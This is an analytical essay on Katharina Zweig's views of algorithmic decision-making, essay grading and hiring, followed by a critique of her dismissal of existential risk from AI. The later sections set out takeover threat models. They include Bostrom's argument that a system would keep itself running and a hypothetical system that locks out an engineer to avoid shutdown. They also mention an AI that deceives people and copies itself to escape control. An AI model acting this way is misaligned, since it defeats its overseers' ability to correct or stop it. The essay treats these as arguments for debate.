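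His report also points out a problem with simply requiring human involvement. European data protection law obliges operators to tell people about automated decisions and the logic behind them, but only if the decisions are fully automated. A bank might escape this duty by having a clerk confirm each score. Krafft and colleagues mention the same loophole. Martini reads the law more strictly and holds that the human must contribute something of their own to the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Even so, a rule that merely required a person to be involved could leave applicants with less information than before.

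### Grading school essays

Zweig's advice on essays rests on her claim, reported by TUM Campus Heilbronn, that a language model asked to grade an essay produces text that looks like an evaluation but does not correspond to any value judgement. According to the report, the machine has learned to measure features such as word choice and sentence length, which do not measure content. In an experiment mentioned in the report, none of the AI's suggestions for improvement suited the essay in question, but the report gives no details of the model or the number of essays.

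The explanation, as reported, fits older essay-scoring software better than language models. Many older programs calculated marks from measured features. In 2014 the writing teacher Les Perelman and a group of students built a generator of pompous nonsense whose essays earned high marks from commercial scoring software. Language models learn to predict text, and nobody programs them to count words per sentence. They can respond to content, for instance by pointing out a wrong date or a contradiction. Their marks may still depend too much on style, but this needs testing. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Zweig's 2025 book, in which she argues that language models do parts of what humans do when they judge.

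The usual test of a grading model is how often it agrees with teachers. Suppose two teachers independently mark 100 essays and give the same grade to 60 of them. A model that also matches each teacher on about 60 agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. This would be good evidence that its grades are not arbitrary, but it would not prove that the model had assessed the content, since long and fluent essays often deserve good marks. To test that, researchers would also have to change the facts or the argument while keeping the style, and see whether the grade fell.

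Zweig's other point, that a grade is a value judgement for which somebody must answer, does not depend on any agreement figure. A pupil can ask a teacher why an argument failed to convince, and the teacher can reconsider. This is a good reason to keep a teacher in charge of final marks, but not to forbid a model's comments on a practice essay, which the pupil can ignore.

### Graded rules or a general ban

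The advice from Heilbronn seems to contradict the 2020 framework, which allows software to help select job applicants and detect cancer, as long as inspectors can check it thoroughly. Krafft and colleagues explain there how people and machines can divide the work of predicting a risk such as cancer. Software finds more of the real cases in scans than humans do but raises many more false alarms, so experts check the scans it marks as positive.

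Part of the conflict may come from how the host summarised the evening. The same report quotes Zweig's advice to use only AI systems "whose quality you can verify", which would make little sense if she opposed them all. Saatkorn's podcast page, *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, describes hiring, in the host's words rather than Zweig's, as a complex value judgement for which machines are suited only to a very limited extent. It doesn't call for a ban either, and concludes that AI can support the process while humans remain responsible.

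An older, undated Deutsche Bank interview, *In critical areas, AI does not work today*, suggests where she draws the line. She objects to systems that evaluate people or predict their behaviour, but sees promise in individualised medical treatment and would like companies to use AI more in production. She also argues that autonomous weapons violate the presumption of innocence, so nobody should use them even if 99.99% of their decisions were correct.

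On this reading, "predict risks" means predicting what people will do, so cancer scans are not affected. Job applicants remain a difficulty, because selecting them means evaluating people, which the framework permits under supervision. The two positions are compatible, since someone can advise employers against a practice without wanting the state to forbid it. The Heilbronn talk also dealt largely with language models, which have not been validated for a particular employer's vacancies unless that employer has done it. But an employer who has tested a purpose-built system, opened it to inspectors and given staff time to overrule it would satisfy the framework, and the four-step argument gives that employer no convincing reason to stop using it.

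## Her dismissal of existential risk and the case against it

According to TUM Campus Heilbronn, which hosted her talk, Zweig opposed the fear that AI will "kill us humans or take away our jobs". The host gives as reasons, in its own words, that machines have no intelligence comparable to that of humans and cannot adapt to changing situations.

Her forecast about jobs is fairly precise. She expects machines to take over about 80% of the routine processes that have always filled 20% of people's time:

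0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16

That is a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. Even if the true figure were much higher, extinction would be no more likely, so the two fears need separate answers.

Zweig presumably rejects an existential risk from AI, meaning a risk that it will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She cannot mean that machines never kill, since she opposes autonomous weapons.

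### Her reasons for doubt

Zweig had explained her view of machine intelligence two years earlier in an essay on whether AI will replace us. It appeared in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a magazine issue from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education whose other contributors included the engineer Ralf Otte. She finds it misleading to say that machines "learn by themselves", because people choose the method, the training data and the standard of quality. She writes that no AI system goes onto the internet to collect data for a goal of its own.

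She concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would replace human decisions only where they detect facts or risks and people can check the results. In her view, machines could not become truly creative because they cannot find the narrow zone between the obvious and the absurd. She compared their ideas to the work of hundreds of first-year apprentices, interesting but not quite what anyone needs.

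Her 2025 book comes closer to discussing superintelligence. Zweig describes those who expect superhuman machines soon, citing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as an example. Altman thought that within a few years a superintelligence might fix the climate, build a colony on Mars and discover all the laws of physics. She notes that he has his own interests to pursue. She also explains artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do every task a human can, and adds that such a machine is thought to need consciousness.

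The book names several people who warn about such systems, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also summarises the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. Zweig comments that people have thought AI dangerous for decades, and that this has more to do with us than with the systems. She may be right about the psychology, but explaining why people are afraid does not show that they are mistaken, and past false alarms are a poor guide if the new systems can do much more than the old ones.

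### The people who disagree

Nobody who warns of extinction from AI seems to have responded to Zweig by name, at least in German. The arguments against her position therefore come from people who were addressing others.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes the most pessimistic view. It holds that if anyone builds superintelligence soon with methods like today's, "the most likely outcome is human extinction". It argues that nobody understands even present systems well enough to control them completely, and it wants an enforced worldwide moratorium.

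Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed a more cautious statement. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that it lists human extinction as a potential danger, alongside economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In an interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he said that companies should have to prove that such systems are safe and benefit people. He admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft.

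In Germany, the novelist Karl von Wendt, who writes as Karl Olsberg, has campaigned on the issue. Reinhard Heil, a researcher in Karlsruhe, interviewed him about whether AI could escape human control and threaten everyone's survival. An AI could be uncontrollable without being superintelligent. Even a system that was very bad at most human tasks could be hard to stop if it were good enough at deceiving people and copying itself to other computers.

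In his comment on the statement, Bengio says he also wants AI systems that cannot harm people through misuse. Terrorists might use a capable but obedient system to design a weapon, even if the system had no mind of its own. Zweig's reasons, as the host reports them, do not address this case, although it fits her habit of looking for the people behind the machine.

### Is machine intelligence comparable to ours?

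In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move turned out to be strong. AlphaGo had calculated that the chance of a human choosing it was about one in 10,000.

AlphaGo's move is hard to reconcile with the picture of first-year apprentices. It was neither obvious nor absurd, which is close to Zweig's own description of creativity. AlphaGo played it seven years before she wrote her essay.

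A later example comes from mathematics. In July 2025, four months before the Heilbronn talk, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. The organisers set new problems every year, so the model could not have memorised the solutions.

Zweig could reply that games and mathematics suit machines unusually well because clear rules decide what counts as success. She was writing in 2023 mainly about art and decisions, and she thought a creative machine would need reliable data on the latest trends and how people had received them. Proving a theorem does not require such data. But with this reply, she would give up the general claim that machines cannot be truly creative and keep only a claim about taste.

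In her 2025 book, Zweig warns against retreating in this way, observing that people tend to reserve the word "AI" for whatever they thought machines could not do. Calculators stopped being called AI long ago, and so did chess computers, although they were beating world champions by 1997. The same may now happen to mathematical proof.

Her other reason, that machines cannot adapt to changing situations, has better support. Otte, writing in the same magazine issue as Zweig, points out that learning systems very often give wrong answers in situations unlike anything in their training. He writes that a system cannot learn to drive in a village and then drive in Paris the next day. The complaint bot that required an American phone number had a similar weakness.

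But a person who had only ever driven in a village would struggle in Paris too, so humans and machines may differ only in degree. Nobody had trained ChatGPT on the thank-you letter in Zweig's book, yet it made the change she doubted it could. Otte was also describing the systems of 2023, and later models may handle much that those could not. The claim that machines cannot adapt at all is therefore too strong. Researchers have to measure how well each system adapts on each kind of task.

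Comparison with humans may be the wrong test for extinction risk. To be dangerous, a system would need particular skills, such as breaking into computers, making long plans and hiding what it does, but it would not need to be a good all-round colleague. Neither a brilliant move in Go nor an olympiad medal measures those skills. Both examples count against the broad form of Zweig's claim, but they don't show that AI can threaten humanity.

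### Goals without anybody behind them

Zweig's remark that "there's no entity behind it" was about who answers for decisions. It is tempting to use it against existential risk as well, since a thing with no self seems unable to want us dead. Bostrom's argument, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), does not depend on a self. In simplified form it runs:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
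2. Some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. They include staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources.
3. A system far more capable than people would pursue these aims effectively, even where they conflicted with human interests.
4. If its final goal did not protect people, its success could therefore be fatal to them.

Suppose a company tells a system to keep a data centre running and scores it by the hours of operation. An engineer arrives to shut the centre down permanently. Letting her in would add nothing more to the system's score, while locking the door may add another 1,000 hours. A planner that picks the higher score will lock the door, even though it has no fear of death or ill will toward the engineer.

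This shows that a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, but not that disaster is likely. The first step establishes only that a clever system can have bad goals, and the data-centre system is dangerous because someone gave it a crude score and no penalty for disobedience. Developers also train models to accept being switched off. The third step assumes a system that pursues one goal through a long plan, while many AI systems answer a question and stop. Agents that work on a task for days are closer to what Bostrom had in mind.

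Otte's article also shows how little the two sides disagree here. Otte ranks intelligence on eight levels and puts the best systems of 2023 on the third. He calls the idea that they might want to exterminate humanity pure science fiction, because lifeless machines have no will. Yet he concedes that programmers could build in a "simulated will" in the form of goal functions, for which they would be responsible. Bostrom's argument requires only such a function. Otte is right about who would be responsible, but holding the programmers responsible would not undo the harm.

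Zweig argues in her essay that people set the goals. People do choose the training method and the measure of success, but not everything the system learns. Her own account of machine learning weakens her argument here. She writes that nobody can find out from such a system why it decides as it does. People can only watch how it behaves, and what they see holds only for the situations they have observed. She uses this as a reason to keep machines away from value judgements. MIRI concludes from much the same ignorance that nobody could safely control a far more powerful system.

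Anyone who shares Zweig's first conclusion should at least take the second seriously. A bank cannot be sure that a credit model will treat an unusual applicant sensibly, because no test covered a similar case. Developers have the same kind of problem with a model that has never had the chance to escape their control, except that they, unlike the bank, could not correct the mistake.

### How much a small chance should count

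Perhaps extinction is possible but very unlikely. Adriano Mannino and colleagues argued in the discussion paper *Künstliche Intelligenz: Chancen und Risiken* (2015) that extreme harms deserve attention even then. The usual way to express this is to multiply the probability of the harm by its size. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

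A government that took this estimate seriously would spend a lot to reduce the risk. To answer the argument, Zweig would have to argue that the risk is close to zero, which is a much stronger claim than saying that today's machines are less intelligent than people.

However, the result depends almost entirely on the first number, the probability of extinction. A probability of one in a billion gives eight expected deaths, while 10% gives 800 million. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher, and that the public was shocked to learn this. The article links the alarm to a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Such odds are personal judgements. Insurers can count car crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, so readers have no simple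 way to tell whether an estimate of 10% was made carefully.

Letting very small probabilities dominate decisions is also dangerous. If a harm is large enough, almost any story about it can outweigh the certain suffering of people whom software already treats unfairly. A measure's value for policy depends on how much it lowers the risk. By this arithmetic, a programme that only produces reports saves no lives, while one that cuts the chance from 0.10% to 0.09% saves 800,000 expected lives.

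The risk matrix Zweig developed with Krafft gives more weight to extreme harm than she does. Neither of its axes measures how likely the damage is, and extinction would get the worst possible score on both, because nobody would be left to appeal. Krafft and Zweig designed the matrix for software that judges people, so it would be unfair to treat it as her verdict on superintelligence. But it shows that she has accepted strict rules in other cases without first asking for a precise probability.

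### Whether talk of extinction lets companies off

Many who share Zweig's doubts object mainly that the warnings serve the companies that issue them. The introduction to *Das Hauptproblem ist die Verantwortungslosigkeit* (Bergt, 2026), an interview with the AI researcher Theresa Züger in the newspaper taz, says that technology executives who hold forth about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility. In 2023, Otte had suspected more specifically that manufacturers encourage the fear of independent machines because a machine that counts as a legal person could take over their liability.

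The journalist Eva Wolfangel makes a related complaint about her own profession. In the Übermedien podcast *Natürlich können wir sie aufhalten* ("Of course we can stop them", 2026), she argues that the media keep spreading the AI companies' narratives and have a weakness for dystopias. This supports Zweig's suspicion that we can learn something about people from the fear.

The criticism is strongest where an executive presents disaster as something the technology might do by itself, as if no one had decided to build it. It works less well against others who warn of disaster. MIRI says that the builders "cannot be relied upon to stop in time" and wants to halt their most ambitious work. Russell would make them prove safety in advance. Both demands place more responsibility on companies and would cost them money. A self-serving warning can also be true.

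Research on the subject also deserves some of the scepticism. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 papers on existential risk from AI and found many unsupported claims. Heil had previously interviewed von Wendt, so he had listened to the other side. Their finding is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom, but it is not evidence that the risk is negligible, since a badly argued claim can still be correct.

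Some people who reject the extinction scenario still think AI can cause harm. The Viennese information-systems researcher Sarah Spiekermann, interviewed in profil's *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), considers some consequences of AI "apocalyptic" but does not believe that computers will soon wipe out humanity. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues for addressing more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources.

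That ordering makes sense where the two kinds of work compete for the same people and money, but often they don't have to. Inspectors who can examine a company's training data and stop a faulty system would help against both unfair hiring tools and dangerous agents. Krafft, Zweig and König compared their strictest form of accountability to the testing of aircraft autopilots, and Russell also uses aircraft as his model of safety.

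But Zweig's demand for a responsible person relies partly on sanctions, which come after the harm. With credit scores, a fine for one bank may make other banks more careful, but after an extinction there would be no court to impose a fine and no company left to deter. If the risk is real, only checks before the system runs can help.

### How long limited abilities can reassure

Zweig's two reasons from Heilbronn describe what machines could not do in November 2025, while most of the warnings concern later systems. MIRI warns about far more powerful systems that it expects in the coming years. The statement that Hinton and Bengio signed is about companies racing to build AI that outdoes humans at nearly every mental task within a decade. Zweig could therefore be right that the machines of 2025 were too limited to endanger humanity, and the warnings about their successors could also be right.

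The argument for existential risk also has a gap. A more capable system is dangerous only if developers also fail to give it aims that protect people, or to keep it under control. MIRI expects them to fail because people understand so little about today's models. That ignorance is a good reason for caution, but it is not enough to show that extinction is the most likely outcome.

Zweig's reassurance is more temporary than she may have intended. If limited ability protects us, that protection shrinks with every more capable model. Her argument would last longer if she could name something that a catastrophe requires and that machines will never have. Consciousness does not qualify if Bostrom is right, and adaptability is a matter of degree that can change from one model to the next. Someone would have to test her second reason again on each new generation of models before relying on it.
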